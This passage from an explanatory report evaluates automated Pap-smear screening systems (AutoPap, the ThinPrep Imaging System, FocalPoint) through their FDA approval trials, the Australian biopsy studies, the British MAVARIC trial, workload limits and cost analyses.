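The count would also be incomplete. When a cytotechnologist missed an abnormal slide and the machine then cleared it, both practices classified it as normal, so there was no disagreement to settle and the slide counted as a true negative. In the invented example, the machine clears 10 abnormal slides, and the manual first reading misses two of them. Only the random recheck could reveal those two.

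Even a count of zero would leave some doubt. If an event never occurs in a set of trials, the highest plausible rate, at 95% confidence, is about three divided by the number of trials. For 6,300 unread slides, that is one in 2,100. In its 1994 guidance, the FDA put the number of Pap tests in the United States at over 50 million a year and warned that small differences in a device's performance could therefore have major consequences. If every laboratory had left a quarter of its slides unread, an error rate of one in 2,100 would have meant about 6,000 unread abnormal slides a year. This is an upper limit, not an estimate, but it shows how imprecisely even 25,000 slides can measure the rate of a rare error.

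### Experts at a microscope as the standard of truth

The truth-determination process established what was on the slide without confirming what was in the woman's cervix. In its 1994 guidance, the FDA ranked the possible standards by strength of evidence: clinical outcome first, then biopsy, then colposcopy with directed sampling. It placed refereed slide reading, in which experts settle the diagnosis at the microscope, below all of these as a "surrogate".

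The agency nevertheless accepted slide reading for devices that use conventional smears, as long as the readers did not know one another's results. Taking biopsies from thousands of women with negative slides would have been impractical, and it is fair to judge a machine that reads slides by what an expert can find on them.

But this kind of standard counts an extra abnormal slide as a success whatever the consequences for the woman. ASCUS is the mildest and least certain abnormal category, and many women with an ASCUS result have no lesion that needs treatment. A practice could improve its score for "ASCUS or worse" mainly by finding more ASCUS slides. Doctors most want to find CIN2+, and refereed slide reading does not show how many of the additional slides came from women who had it.

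Grouping the results adds to the problem, because "LSIL or worse" combines low-grade changes, which usually need no treatment, with HSIL and cancer. In the invented example, the 200 abnormal slides might consist of 160 LSIL and 40 HSIL. Manual practice might find 129 LSIL and 34 HSIL, for a total of 163, and assisted practice might find 141 LSIL and 31 HSIL, for a total of 172. Assisted practice would then be superior at "LSIL or worse" even though it missed three more HSIL slides, the ones that matter most.

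The headline results are grouped as the FDA's guidance had suggested, into three treatment categories (negative, ASCUS, and LSIL and above). The gain in LSIL probably did not conceal a large loss in HSIL. NeoPath's engineers had reported that slide scores rose with the severity of the diagnosis, so the lowest-scoring quarter should hold fewer HSIL slides than LSIL ones. The two possible cancers that the assisted practice found also count in its favour, although two slides are very few. Both that result and the engineers' data came from studies of the manufacturer's own machine.

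The licence also goes somewhat beyond the headline results because it covers adenocarcinoma, a cancer of glandular cells, and its precursors, while ASCUS and LSIL are both categories of squamous change. Glandular cancers are rarer, and the guidance had advised companies to plan post-approval studies for conditions too rare to test properly beforehand.

### NeoPath's part in the evidence

NeoPath built the machine, submitted the data and had close ties to the people who published the data. In the 1999 companion paper, Wilbur listed both NeoPath and a hospital in Rochester, New York, as affiliations and gave NeoPath's Redmond address for correspondence. Several of his co-authors worked for NeoPath's customers. According to The Dark Report, SmithKline Beecham agreed in October 1995 to take 12 to 15 AutoPaps and bought ten more in June 1997. Quest, then called Corning Clinical Laboratories, also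 signed for several machines in October 1995.

These ties are not unusual for a medical device, because the manufacturer normally has to produce the evidence for its own application. The laboratories that owned AutoPaps were also the ones with staff who could run them. The ties are more a reason for someone else to repeat the trial than a reason to disbelieve it. They matter most where investigators have some discretion, such as in excluding slides or settling a borderline diagnosis.

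Nelson publicly defended the 25% rate by saying that NeoPath had asked for less than the machine could do, and that at this rate it had "demonstrable superiority and accuracy". His point about the cautious rate is fair, since the lowest-ranked slides should be the safest to clear. But the superiority he cited was that of the whole practice, so it does not answer the objection that the directed recheck may have made up for abnormal slides in the unread group.

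### The extension to liquid-based slides

The 1998 approval covered only conventional smears, which liquid-based slides were beginning to replace. The FDA approved AutoCyte's liquid-based method, PREP (later SurePath), on 17 June 1999, but not for use with the AutoPap. AutoCyte and NeoPath merged that autumn to form TriPath, which then asked the FDA to let laboratories use the two products together, as The Gray Sheet's *TriPath Imaging, Inc* reported.

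TriPath filed the request in October 1999 and added data from a prospective, masked trial in December 2000. It was still waiting for a decision in April 2001, and The Gray Sheet's *TriPath Imaging* (2001) described a choice between accepting a more limited label to save time and collecting more data to support the label the company wanted.

A former employee had also questioned whether the AutoPap was suitable for screening thin-layer slides. According to The Gray Sheet's *TriPath Imaging's PREPmate*, the FDA said it would not approve the supplement until it had investigated the concern. The FDA approved the supplement later in 2001, but the ceiling on unread slides stayed at 25%, below the rates Nelson had expected in 1998.

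## How does guided reading work, and what did its approval trials show?

In guided reading, a person looks only at the fields that a machine has selected, unless something there looks wrong. Cytyc, the Massachusetts company that made ThinPrep slides, built its ThinPrep Imaging System entirely on this principle, and the FDA approved it on 6 June 2003. BD later added guided reading to FocalPoint.

Both systems did at least as well as manual reading in their approval trials, though the ThinPrep result for high-grade slides could be due to chance. An Australian study of ThinPrep slides found that guided reading was no more accurate than manual reading. The gain in speed is much better established, and it led to a dispute over how many slides one person should read in a day.

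### From the stain to the microscope

The product label, Cytyc's *Imaging System*, and the FDA's review of the evidence, which Innolitics' *ThinPrep (R) Imaging System* reproduces, describe the process:

1. The laboratory prepares the slide on a ThinPrep processor and colours it with Cytyc's own stain. The software relies partly on how dark the nuclei are, so a stain of unpredictable strength would mislead it.
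2. Staff load up to 250 slides into an image processor. It scans each one, chooses 22 fields of view and stores their positions as x and y coordinates.
3. A cytotechnologist puts the slide on the Review Scope, a microscope with a motorised stage. The scope looks up the coordinates and moves to the next field each time the cytotechnologist presses a key.
4. If all 22 fields look normal, the cytotechnologist can report the slide as negative. If any field contains abnormal cells, the cytotechnologist marks it, and the scope then moves across the whole cell area, about 120 fields, for a full search.

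Stored coordinates are useless if the cells move after the scan, which can happen when a cover slip slides on wet adhesive. Cytyc therefore measured how hard people press on slides and found that rough handling exerted about 8 ounces of force. After two hours in a drying oven, the adhesive bond withstood more than 12 ounces.

The image processor could not read 7.1% of the slides in the approval trial, mostly because of air bubbles, and people read those in full. Older slides can fail much more often. *Comparison of the Diagnostic Utility of Manual Screening and the ThinPrep Imaging* (Özcan, Kımıloğlu and colleagues, 2020) used 1,500 slides from a Turkish hospital's archive, and the machine could not read about 300 of them. About 70 still failed after staff soaked them in solvent and replaced the cover slips.

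### Why 22 fields?

Cytyc chose the number of machine-selected fields after a small experiment in which two cytotechnologists read 208 slides manually and later reread them with different numbers of fields. The first cytotechnologist had 18 abnormal slides to find.

| Reading method | Abnormal slides missed by first reader | Abnormal slides missed by second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Full manual search | 3 | 0 |
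| 15 fields | 4 | 3 |
| 20 fields | 2 | 1 |
| 25 fields | 5 | 2 |

Twenty fields gave the best results, and Cytyc added two more to show clusters of cells. But the experiment is weak evidence that 20 fields are better than 25. The 25 fields included the same 20 plus five others, so the extra fields can't have hidden any abnormal cells. Both readers still missed more slides with 25 fields, which suggests that much of the variation came from chance or lapses of attention.

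In a second test, Cytyc checked whether the chosen fields would reveal cancer. It made 33 slides from the samples of women with biopsy-confirmed cancer, and some slides had as few as 5 to 20 cancer cells. On all 33, the 22 fields included cells abnormal enough to trigger a full search. On two of the slides, the abnormal cells in those fields were not cancer cells, so the cancer could only have been found in the full search. The lack of failures is reassuring, but by the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 9%.

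The fields seem to work less well for glandular abnormalities, those in the mucus-producing cells of the cervical canal. Hologic's *Operation Summary and Clinical Information*, the label for a later model, reports a study in which cytotechnologists repeatedly viewed the original system's fields. They saw something abnormal in 98% of readings of HSIL slides but only 63% of readings of slides with atypical glandular cells. Abnormal cells appeared in 20 of the 22 fields on a typical HSIL slide but in only two on a typical glandular slide, so readers of glandular slides had fewer chances to notice them. The 63% is imprecise because the study included few glandular slides.

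### What the reader still decides

The cytotechnologist decides whether anything in the 22 fields looks abnormal, whether the slide has enough cells, and whether there are signs of infection. In a full search, the cytotechnologist can look anywhere on the slide, and a pathologist then reviews slides that still seem abnormal.

On a slide that passes, a person sees only about 22 of the 120 fields. Guided reading is therefore a partial rule-out, because the machine excludes roughly four fifths of each negative slide from human review. The safeguard is that a person checks the remaining fifth, which should contain the most suspicious cells. If the machine ranks the cells badly, the person cannot tell from the fields shown.

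Any suspicion triggers a full search, so the number of full searches also depends on how easily a reader becomes suspicious. Hologic timed three cytotechnologists on sets of slides, about 10% of which were abnormal. One fully searched about a third of the slides, while the other two fully searched between 14% and 21%. A reader who seldom does a full search saves more time but is more likely to dismiss the only warning on a slide.

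FocalPoint originally offered no such guidance. When the FDA reviewed the ThinPrep system in 2003, laboratories with a FocalPoint still searched in full every slide it had not cleared. BD then added the Guided Screener, a motorised microscope that shows 10 fields. CancerNetwork's *FDA Approves New Imaging System to Enhance Cervical Cancer Detection* (2008) reported its approval for SurePath slides that December.

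A laboratory that uses every feature of FocalPoint can therefore leave the lowest-ranked slides unread and look at only 10 fields on many of the rest. The ThinPrep system shows more than 10 fields for every slide it can process.

### The ThinPrep approval trial

*Assisted primary screening using the automated ThinPrep Imaging System* (Biscotti, Dawson and colleagues, 2005) reports Cytyc's main trial, which ran at four American laboratories. Two cytotechnologists at each site read slides manually and then, at least 48 days later, read the same slides with the machine, in a different order and without knowing their earlier results.

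This design isolates the reading method better than NeoPath's 1998 trial did, because the same person read each slide both times, with no machine-directed recheck. But manual reading always came first, so having seen the slides before could have affected the second reading.

The trial enrolled 10,742 women. After Cytyc removed slides with study errors, slides the machine could not read and inadequate samples, 9,550 remained. Three independent pathologists set the reference diagnosis for every slide on which the two readings differed or were both abnormal.

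| Reference diagnosis | Slides | Manual sensitivity | Guided sensitivity | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCUS or worse | 692 | 75.6% | 82.0% | +6.4 (2.6 to 10.0) |
| LSIL or worse | 375 | 79.7% | 79.2% | −0.5 (−5.0 to 4.0) |
| HSIL or worse | 139 | 74.1% | 79.9% | +5.8 (−1.1 to 12.6) |

Only the first difference is statistically significant. The confidence intervals for the other two include zero, so chance could explain those differences. For HSIL or worse, the difference is eight slides, 111 against 103. Specificity barely changed at any level.

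These sensitivities also overstate the danger of both methods, because an HSIL slide read as LSIL counted as a miss even though the woman would still have had some follow-up. Readers called six of the 138 HSIL slides negative with manual reading and two with guided reading. Those errors would have given women a false all-clear, but there were too few of them to show a difference between the methods.

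The pathologists also examined a random 428 of the 8,550 slides that both readings had called negative. NeoPath's trial had assumed such slides were true negatives. Three of the 428 were ASCUS and none was worse. By the rule of three, both readings could have missed at most about 60 slides with LSIL or worse, which is not trivial compared with the 375 that the trial identified.

Guided reading was worse than manual reading at recognising inadequate slides. The reference review found 58 slides that were unfit to read, of which manual reading had caught only 17 and guided reading only eight. A woman with an inadequate slide should have another test, but she loses that chance if the slide is reported as negative. Cytyc responded by telling laboratories to count cells in a set number of fields instead of judging by eye.

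The change in sensitivity also varied between laboratories. For ASCUS or worse, the largest gain (14.4 points) was at the site with the lowest manual sensitivity (63.1%), and the only loss (2.8 points) was at the site with the highest (87.2%). Guided reading may help weak readers most, though some of this pattern would arise by chance, because a site with an unluckily low manual score has more room to improve.

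Cytyc changed the hardware, the software and the stain after this trial. It tested the revised system on only 537 usable slides, including some added because they were known to be abnormal. Sensitivity for HSIL or worse was 74.4% with guided reading and 63.4% with manual reading, and this time the difference was statistically significant. This more favourable result is for the version that Cytyc sold, but it comes from the smaller study, which had three readers.

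### The FocalPoint Guided Screener trial

The gain was much larger for FocalPoint's Guided Screener. *The Becton Dickinson FocalPoint GS Imaging System* (Wilbur, Black-Schaffer and colleagues, 2009) compared it with manual practice on 12,313 SurePath slides. Sensitivity for HSIL or worse was 85.3% in the guided arm and 65.7% in the manual arm, a gain of 19.6 percentage points. For LSIL or worse, the gain was 9.8 points.

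Specificity fell by 2.6 points, which Wilbur and colleagues describe as small, but the effect depends on how many women have disease. Suppose 100 of 10,000 slides are truly HSIL or worse. A 19.6-point gain in sensitivity would find about 20 more of these, while a 2.6-point loss in specificity would produce about 257 more false alarms among the other 9,900, or about 13 for each extra HSIL-or-worse slide found. Some of the false alarms would be LSIL slides graded too high, from women who would need some follow-up anyway.

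For ASC-US or worse (ASC-US is the newer abbreviation for ASCUS), the two arms did not differ significantly in sensitivity or specificity, so guided reading did not clearly find more abnormal slides overall. Guided readers may instead have given higher grades to slides that manual readers also called abnormal, which would increase both correct and false HSIL results. A higher grade can still matter to the woman, because doctors act on HSIL more quickly.

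As in the AutoPap trial, the manual arm had ordinary quality-control rescreening, while in the guided arm the machine chose which slides to reread. The 19.6 points therefore measure the effect of the whole FocalPoint procedure, including that choice, and showing a reader 10 fields could have a smaller effect on its own.

### Better reading or better slides?

Expert slide reading was the standard of truth in both approval trials. Two Australian studies used biopsies instead.

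The larger study took place in a Sydney laboratory in 2004 and 2005. Davey, d'Assuncao and colleagues (2007), in *Accuracy of reading liquid based cytology slides using the ThinPrep Imager*, analysed 55,164 split samples. For each, the sample taker smeared cells onto a glass slide and then rinsed the brush in fluid, from which the laboratory made a ThinPrep slide. Cytologists read the smear manually and the ThinPrep slide with the Imager.

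When both slides in a pair lead to the same referral, both methods detect the same cases, so the comparison depends on the pairs that disagree. In 550 pairs, only the machine-guided reading was CIN1 or worse, and biopsies in that group found 133 cases of CIN2+. In 294 pairs, only the smear was CIN1 or worse, and biopsies found 62 cases. Guided reading of ThinPrep slides detected 71 more cases, or 1.29 per 1,000 women, and led to 170 more biopsies. The difference grew to 85 cases when a pathologist reread the tissue without knowing the slide results.

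The study is good evidence for replacing manually read smears with machine-guided ThinPrep slides. If anything, the method put ThinPrep at a disadvantage, because its slides were made only from the cells left on the brush. But the laboratory changed the slide and the reading method together, so the study can't show which change led to the extra disease being found.

Roberts, Thurloe and colleagues (2007), in *A three-armed trial of the ThinPrep Imaging System*, separated the effect of the slide type from the effect of the machine. They used 11,416 routine smears with matching ThinPrep slides, plus 103 ThinPrep slides already known to be abnormal. Readers examined the smears manually, and the ThinPrep slides both manually and with the machine.

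On the routine samples, guided reading of ThinPrep slides detected 73.4% of biopsy-confirmed high-grade disease, while manual reading of smears detected 57.8%, which agrees with Davey and colleagues. When both methods were used on ThinPrep slides, however, guided reading detected 81.1% of high-grade disease and manual reading detected 86.8%. The difference was not statistically significant, so it doesn't prove that guided reading is worse, but it also doesn't support the idea that guidance improved detection. In this study, the improvement over smears more likely came from the ThinPrep slides.

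Contemporary OB/GYN's *Liquid-based cytology detects more cervical cancer* discusses the Davey study alongside a trial by Ronco's team, in which liquid-based slides were not significantly better than smears at detecting CIN2 or worse. If that result holds elsewhere, liquid-based slides alone would not explain the Sydney gain.

Some laboratories also reported finding more disease after they bought the machine. Lozano's laboratory recorded 38% more HSIL, according to *Does the ThinPrep Imaging System increase the detection of high-risk HPV-positive ASC-US*, though other studies found the two methods equivalent. Before-and-after counts are weak evidence because a laboratory's patients and staff can change over the same period, and because they count slide results rather than confirmed disease.

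In the two best early estimates for high-grade results, guided reading did 5.8 percentage points better than manual reading of the same ThinPrep slides in Cytyc's trial and 5.7 points worse in the study by Roberts and colleagues. Neither difference was statistically significant. The British MAVARIC trial, which Kitchener and colleagues designed around biopsy results, later found guided reading 8% less sensitive than manual reading in relative terms.

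### Speed and the daily limit

Guided reading was faster in every comparison. Davey and colleagues cite an average of 4.7 minutes for a machine-guided ThinPrep slide and 10.6 minutes for a manually read smear in their laboratory. Part of that gain again comes from the type of slide, since Roberts and colleagues found that guidance raised productivity by 54% over manual reading of smears but by only 27% over manual reading of ThinPrep slides.

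In Cytyc's approval trial, cytotechnologists at the four sites averaged between 68 and 80 slides a day when they read manually, and between 109 and 204 with the machine. Their speed roughly doubled, which is less than the fivefold gain implied by viewing 22 fields instead of 120, partly because some slides still needed a full search.

The FDA used these rates to set a limit of 200 slides a day for the ThinPrep system, double the legal maximum for manual reading. The rates were extrapolated to an eight-hour day. Only one site averaged more than 200, and its cytotechnologists spent just 4.5 hours a day on guided reading. At the one site where cytotechnologists did guided reading for nearly eight hours a day, the average was 109. The trial therefore provided little evidence that a person could read 200 slides in a full day and still be alert at the end.

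The 200-slide daily limit also allowed up to 100 full searches, so a cytotechnologist could in principle review only the fields on 100 slides and do both a field review and a full search on another 100. That workload equals the daily maximum for manual screening plus 200 sets of 22 fields.

Paxton (2010), in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, writes that the workload limit had begun "to be bent" in regulations and in laboratories. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which enforces the federal laboratory rules, reported problems with both guided systems, and the FDA investigated, according to Gagnon (2012). A later presentation by the FDA (2016) explains that laboratories had been counting slides inconsistently. In July 2010, the agency told them how to do it:

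- a slide that gets only a full manual search counts as 1;
- a slide on which the reader views only the selected fields counts as 0.5;
- a slide that gets both counts as 1.5.

Under the FDA notice, the total may not exceed 100 in a day of at least eight hours. By this count, the heavy day described above comes to 200 (100 × 0.5 + 100 × 1.5), twice the limit.

The new limit depends on the share of slides that need a full search, *p*. The average guided slide counts as 0.5(1 − *p*) + 1.5*p* = 0.5 + *p*, so a person can read at most 100/(0.5 + *p*) slides in a day.

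| Share of guided slides that need a full search | Maximum slides a day |
|---|---|
| 0% | 200 |
| 10% | 166 |
| 20% | 142 |
| 50% | 100 |

A cytotechnologist could therefore reach the old limit of 200 slides only on a day when no slide looked suspicious. If half or more of the slides need a full search, guided reading allows no more slides a day than manual reading.

Even the half-slide value may be too low. It allows 2.4 minutes to view the fields, check the woman's history and record the result. When Hologic timed three cytotechnologists over full working days on its later Integrated Imager, it assigned a fields-only slide a value of 0.65, or 0.85 if the reader had to wait about 90 seconds for the scan. The 0.65 value is the fairer comparison because the older system also scans slides in advance. If 20% of slides needed a full search, a value of 0.65 would cut the daily maximum from 142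 slides to 117. Hologic timed only three readers, on a different microscope, so the right value for every laboratory remains uncertain.

Workload limits matter because reading faster may reduce accuracy. Özcan and colleagues cite work by Renshaw and Elsheikh in which the ThinPrep system's performance on HSIL slides fell as readers' workload rose. Birdsong (2012), speaking for a group of professional societies, told federal advisers that the limits for guided systems needed to be reassessed with a focus on sensitivity. At the same meeting, Gill (2012), in *Automated Cytology Workload*, argued that almost any lower limit would be an improvement, but that changing the number alone would not be enough.

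## What did the MAVARIC trial find?

In the MAVARIC trial, guided reading found 8% fewer cases of CIN2+ than a full manual search of the same slides. FocalPoint marked more than a fifth of the slides "no further review", and these contained only 10 of the 321 known cases of CIN2+. Among women who had come for routine screening, they contained two of 222 cases.

### Two readings of the same slide

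MAVARIC stands for Manual Assessment Versus Automated Reading In Cytology. The Health Technology Assessment programme, a British public research fund, commissioned the trial. BD and Hologic trained the staff and supplied indicative prices, but neither company helped run the study or analyse its results.

The Manchester Cytology Centre read slides from 72,837 women between March 2006 and February 2009. Kitchener and colleagues first randomised general practices and clinics to ThinPrep or SurePath, because a single practice could not easily use both. They then randomised individual slides. Cytoscreeners read 24,566 slides manually only, and 48,271 both with a machine and manually. A slide in the paired group went through these steps:

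1. The machine scanned the slide, and a cytoscreener looked at the selected fields, with a full search if anything seemed abnormal. FocalPoint's NFR slides skipped this step.
2. A second person gave a rapid review to every slide that the first reading had called negative or inadequate, and to the NFR slides.
3. The trial coordinator took away the results and put the slide, with no ink marks on it, back among the laboratory's ordinary work.
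4. A cytoscreener searched the whole slide manually, and negative and inadequate slides again got a rapid review.
5. Senior staff checked the abnormal slides, and the worse of the two results decided the woman's care.

Because some slides were read only manually, the manual readers could not tell whether a machine had already been used on a slide. The laboratory also used Hologic's darker stain on all its ThinPrep slides, because a difference in colour would have identified the trial slides. The trial probably did not change how people read, since among routine samples, manual readers called 5.48% of the adequate slides abnormal in the paired group and 5.52% in the manual-only group.

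The endpoint was CIN2+ on histology. Women with moderate dyskaryosis or worse were referred directly to colposcopy. Those with borderline or mild changes had an HPV test, and most who tested positive were also referred. In the main comparison, a "positive" reading is therefore one that would have led to colposcopy. Women still had colposcopy if only one of the two readings was abnormal, so the methods can be compared fairly.

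### The cases that guided reading missed

The paired group included 707 women with known CIN2+, of whom 404 had CIN3 or worse.

| Which reading was positive | CIN2+ | CIN3+ |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 577 | 340 |
| Manual only | 83 | 39 |
| Guided only | 31 | 21 |
| Neither | 16 | 4 |
| Total | 707 | 404 |

Guided reading found 608 of the CIN2+ cases (577 + 31) and manual reading found 660 (577 + 83). The relative sensitivity is 608/660, or 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 0.95). The lower limit is given as 0.85 in the trial report's summary, but the counts give 0.89. For CIN3+, the relative sensitivity is 0.95 (0.91 to 0.99).

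The 16 cases in the "neither" row are only a partial count of the cases both methods missed. Most of those women had negative slides and were at colposcopy for another reason, such as symptoms or follow-up of an earlier abnormality. Nobody looked for disease in the tens of thousands of other women with two negative readings.

Kitchener and colleagues decided before the trial that guided reading would be acceptable if it lost less than five percentage points of sensitivity. If manual reading finds 79% of CIN2+, an estimate they took from earlier research, a relative loss of 8% is 6.3 points. The confidence interval runs from about 4 to 9 points, so the true loss could be just under five points, but the trial had to show that it was and did not.

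Guided reading did produce fewer false alarms, with a specificity of 97.3% against 96.8% for manual reading. Using a slightly different count from the one in the table, Kitchener and colleagues found that manual reading led to 250 extra colposcopies and detected 47 extra cases of CIN2+, or about one case for every five colposcopies. They considered this worthwhile because doctors already accepted a similar yield from women with mild changes and a positive HPV test.

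The loss of sensitivity was similar with both machines. Among routine samples from women aged 25 to 64, relative sensitivity was 0.90 for FocalPoint and 0.92 for the ThinPrep Imaging System, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Shown to the reader and misjudged

Guided reading can miss disease because the machine fails to select the abnormal fields or because the reader misjudges them. To find out which had happened, two pathologists and the trial coordinator reviewed slides from women with CIN2+ that manual reading had detected but guided reading had missed. They were able to review 61 of the 83. The workstations could no longer display the fields for 16 others, and six were still outstanding when the report went to press.

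In 46 of the 61 missed slides, the abnormal cells were in the fields shown to the reader. The other 15 were location errors, in which the reader never saw the cells. Six of those 15 were NFR slides, for which FocalPoint had selected no fields. Excluding those six slides, the abnormal cells were in view on 46 of 55 missed slides.

Every slide in the review came from a woman with CIN2+, including the ten that both methods had caught and that the investigators added as controls. A reviewer who knew this would have looked harder at a doubtful nucleus than a cytoscreener who expects nearly every slide to be normal. Some of the 46 may therefore have been harder to recognise than the label "interpretation error" suggests.

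The reviewers also looked for reasons behind 39 of the misjudgements. Nine slides had few cells, six had dark, crowded clumps that are difficult to read on any slide, and seven had abnormal cells at the edge of a field. Someone searching a whole slide moves across it in overlapping strips, so a cell at the edge of one view appears nearer the middle of the next. Jumping between 10 or 22 separate fields removes that overlap and the sense of how the rest of the slide looks. The reviewers found no reason for another nine slides.

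Guided readers missed disease mostly by passing over mild changes. On 54 of the 83 missed slides, manual reading had reported only borderline change or mild dyskaryosis. Those two categories made up 5.5% of final results with manual reading and 4.2% with guided reading. The extra results mattered because, among HPV-positive women whose slides looked mildly abnormal to the manual reader but normal to the guided reader, 15% had CIN2+. That is close to the usual rate for HPV-positive women with mildly abnormal slides.

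Inexperience does not seem to be the explanation, because disagreements between the two methods were spread evenly over the three years. A learning effect would have made them less frequent over time.

### The slides marked "no further review"

FocalPoint scanned the 23,404 SurePath slides in the paired group, and the investigators recovered its rankings for 20,882 of them. It had marked 4,569 of these (21.9%) as NFR. Because cytoscreeners had also searched all of those slides manually, the investigators could count abnormalities on slides that a working laboratory might never have looked at.

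| | Routine samples | Other samples | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slides with a known rank | 17,231 | 3,651 | 20,882 |
| Marked NFR | 3,740 (21.7%) | 829 (22.7%) | 4,569 (21.9%) |
| Known CIN2+ | 222 | 99 | 321 |
| Known CIN2+ on NFR slides | 2 (0.9%) | 8 (8.1%) | 10 (3.1%) |
| CIN2+ expected if the same number of slides went unread at random | 48 | 22 | 70 |
| Negative predictive value of NFR | 99.95% | 99.03% | 99.78% |

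Four of the ten women had CIN3 or worse. Two had CIN3, one had glandular disease, and one had a squamous cancer at its earliest stage.

The negative predictive value of 99.78% means that about one NFR slide in 460 came from a woman with known CIN2+. With only ten cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly one in 250 to one in 950. Negative predictive value is always high when disease is rare, which makes the method look better than it is. A laboratory that left slides unread at random would have had a negative predictive value of 98.5%.

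The trial's 20,882 slides included 321 cases, so a random selection of 4,569 slides would contain about 70. FocalPoint's selection contained 10, or 86% fewer. It therefore ranked slides better than chance in a trial run by investigators who had no stake in the machine.

The share of disease lost was 3.1%, with an interval of about 1.5% to 5.7%. That is well below the 8% lost with guided reading, but the two figures are not quite comparable. The 3.1% counts cases on the unread slides, while the 8% is a net loss, after subtracting the 31 cases that only guided reading found.

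NFR also explains little of why guided reading performed poorly with FocalPoint. In routine samples from women aged 25 to 64, guided reading with FocalPoint missed 31 cases that manual reading caught. Only two routine cases were on slides known to be NFR. Most of the missed cases were on slides that a cytoscreener had looked at.

### Routine and other women

NFR performed much worse outside routine screening. These "other" samples came from women who had an earlier abnormality, previous treatment or symptoms, or who were already attending a colposcopy clinic. They made up 18% of the ranked slides but eight of the ten missed cases. If NFR had been equally reliable in both groups, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 500 times.

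FocalPoint cleared almost the same share of slides in each group, 21.7% and 22.7%, even though known disease was twice as common in the second group. The Manchester figures therefore support the American licence's exclusion of high-risk slides. Restricting NFR to routine samples would have removed 829 slides from the unread group, including eight of its ten known cases of disease.

Part of the difference may arise because a larger share of the non-routine group was examined. Among women with NFR slides, 91 of 829 (11%) in the non-routine group went to colposcopy, compared with 26 of 3,740 (0.7%) in the routine group, so the routine group may have more undetected cases. The proportion of referred women who had CIN2+ was about the same in both groups (8 of 91 and 2 of 26). The 0.9% for routine samples is the best available estimate, but it could therefore be too low. It is also based on only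 two cases, with a confidence interval of 0.1% to 3.2%.

If a national programme left 650,000 routine slides unread each year, a rate of two cases in 3,740 slides would mean that about 350 women a year had CIN2+ that manual reading could have found. The uncertainty in that rate gives an interval of about 40 to 1,250 women. The next test, three or five years later, would find the disease in many of them, and some lesions would disappear without treatment.

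### Clearing more than the lowest group

A laboratory that wanted to save more work might also leave the next-lowest group, quintile 5, unread, and then quintile 4.

| Slides left unread | Share of all slides | CIN2+ missed | CIN3+ missed | CIN2+ missed if chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFR only | 21.9% | 10 (3.1%) | 4 | 70 |
| NFR and quintile 5 | 38.5% | 28 (8.7%) | 14 | 124 |
| NFR, quintile 5 and quintile 4 | 54.3% | 46 (14.3%) | 24 | 174 |

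Adding quintile 5 to the NFR category would increase the number of unread slides by about three quarters but nearly triple the number of missed CIN2+ cases. A slide in quintile 5 was more than twice as likely as an NFR slide to come from a woman with CIN2+ (one in 193 compared with one in 457). The total loss of CIN2+ would be 8.7%, about as large as the loss that led the investigators to reject guided reading.

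Even in routine samples, clearing quintile 5 would raise the number of missed cases from two to 11 of 222. The 25% ceiling in the American licence is therefore close to the point where missed cases begin to climb. NeoPath's chief executive had expected regulators to approve higher rates eventually, but on these figures they were right to hold back.

### What a quick second look added

British laboratories already gave every negative slide a 90-second rapid review. The trial tested a compromise in which NFR slides skipped the full search and went straight to rapid review.

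Rapid review did not help much. The reviewers identified 26 of the 4,569 slides as abnormal, but none of the 26 came from the four women with CIN3 or worse. According to the text of the trial report, the most severe disease found in the women with these 26 slides was CIN1, though one of the report's tables seems to list one case of CIN2 as detected by rapid review.

This result is consistent with how slides are classed as NFR. When a woman with disease has an NFR slide, the machine found little on it that looked suspicious, perhaps often because there was little to find. A person checking thousands of cells in 90 seconds is unlikely to do better.

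Rapid review was more useful for finding slides that were unfit to read. The laboratory's final result was "inadequate" for 110 NFR slides (2.4%), nearly the same rate as among all ranked slides. Rapid reviewers identified 45 inadequate slides in the NFR group.

### Faster, duller work

Guided reading was much faster than manual reading. Kitchener and colleagues measured the time in two ways, after the cytoscreeners had used the machines for nearly three years. When timed with a stopwatch, the first reading of a slide took about 5.3 minutes manually, 1.6 minutes with FocalPoint and 1.3 minutes with the ThinPrep system. Daily work records, which also included pauses and paperwork, showed a proportionally smaller saving, with 6.4 to 7.0 minutes for manual reading and 3.0 to 3.2 minutes for guided reading.

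| | FocalPoint | ThinPrep Imaging System | Manual, SurePath | Manual, ThinPrep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First readings per day | 75 | 66 | 42 | 40 |
| First readings per year | 16,063 | 14,246 | 9,028 | 8,511 |

Productivity was 60% to 80% higher with guided reading than with manual reading. At these rates, a laboratory with 80,000 slides a year would need five or six full-time cytoscreeners for guided reading and about nine for manual reading. The gain per day is smaller than the gain per slide because people still had to do rapid reviews, and faster first readings left them with more slides to review.

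The daily totals were far below the 200 slides that American rules allowed at the time. Staff averaged about three hours a day on guided first readings, so very long shifts at the machine can't explain the missed cases.

Only five cytoscreeners answered the staff survey. Four preferred manual reading and one had no preference. All five strongly agreed that guided reading was more monotonous, and four found it easier to concentrate when reading manually. All five reported physical discomfort, including eye strain, back pain and motion sickness, with the ThinPrep microscope, which Hologic later redesigned. Kitchener and colleagues plausibly suggest that boredom could make people overlook abnormal cells in plain view, but the trial did not measure alertness.

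### What it cost

Guided and manual reading cost the laboratory nearly the same per slide, because the price of the equipment offset most of the saving in staff time. Based on the daily work records, guided reading cost £5.31 a slide with FocalPoint, compared with £5.60 for manual reading, and £5.60 with ThinPrep, compared with £5.78. The prices behind these averages, which the manufacturers gave in confidence, are very uncertain. With the least favourable combination of prices, guided reading cost more than manual reading. The figures also assume that each machine runs at full capacity, which few British laboratories had enough slides to achieve.

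Kitchener and colleagues calculated that the total cost per woman was £37.48 with manual reading and £35.60 with guided reading, including sample-taking, HPV tests, colposcopy and treatment. Manual reading found 13.2 cases of CIN2+ per 1,000 women and guided reading found 12.3. Manual reading therefore cost £1.88 more per woman and found about 0.9 more cases per 1,000, at roughly £2,100 per additional case.

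Kitchener and colleagues also modelled the women's lifetime outcomes. Among 10,000 women, the model predicted 69 cervical cancers and 12 deaths with manual reading, and 72 cancers and 13 deaths with guided reading. Manual reading cost £27,863 for each year of life it saved, within the £20,000 to £30,000 range where the British authorities might have decided either way. When the model also counted the distress of false alarms and unnecessary treatment, guided reading had the better result. That reversal depends on quality-of-life figures from outside the trial, and Kitchener and colleagues advise extreme caution with it.

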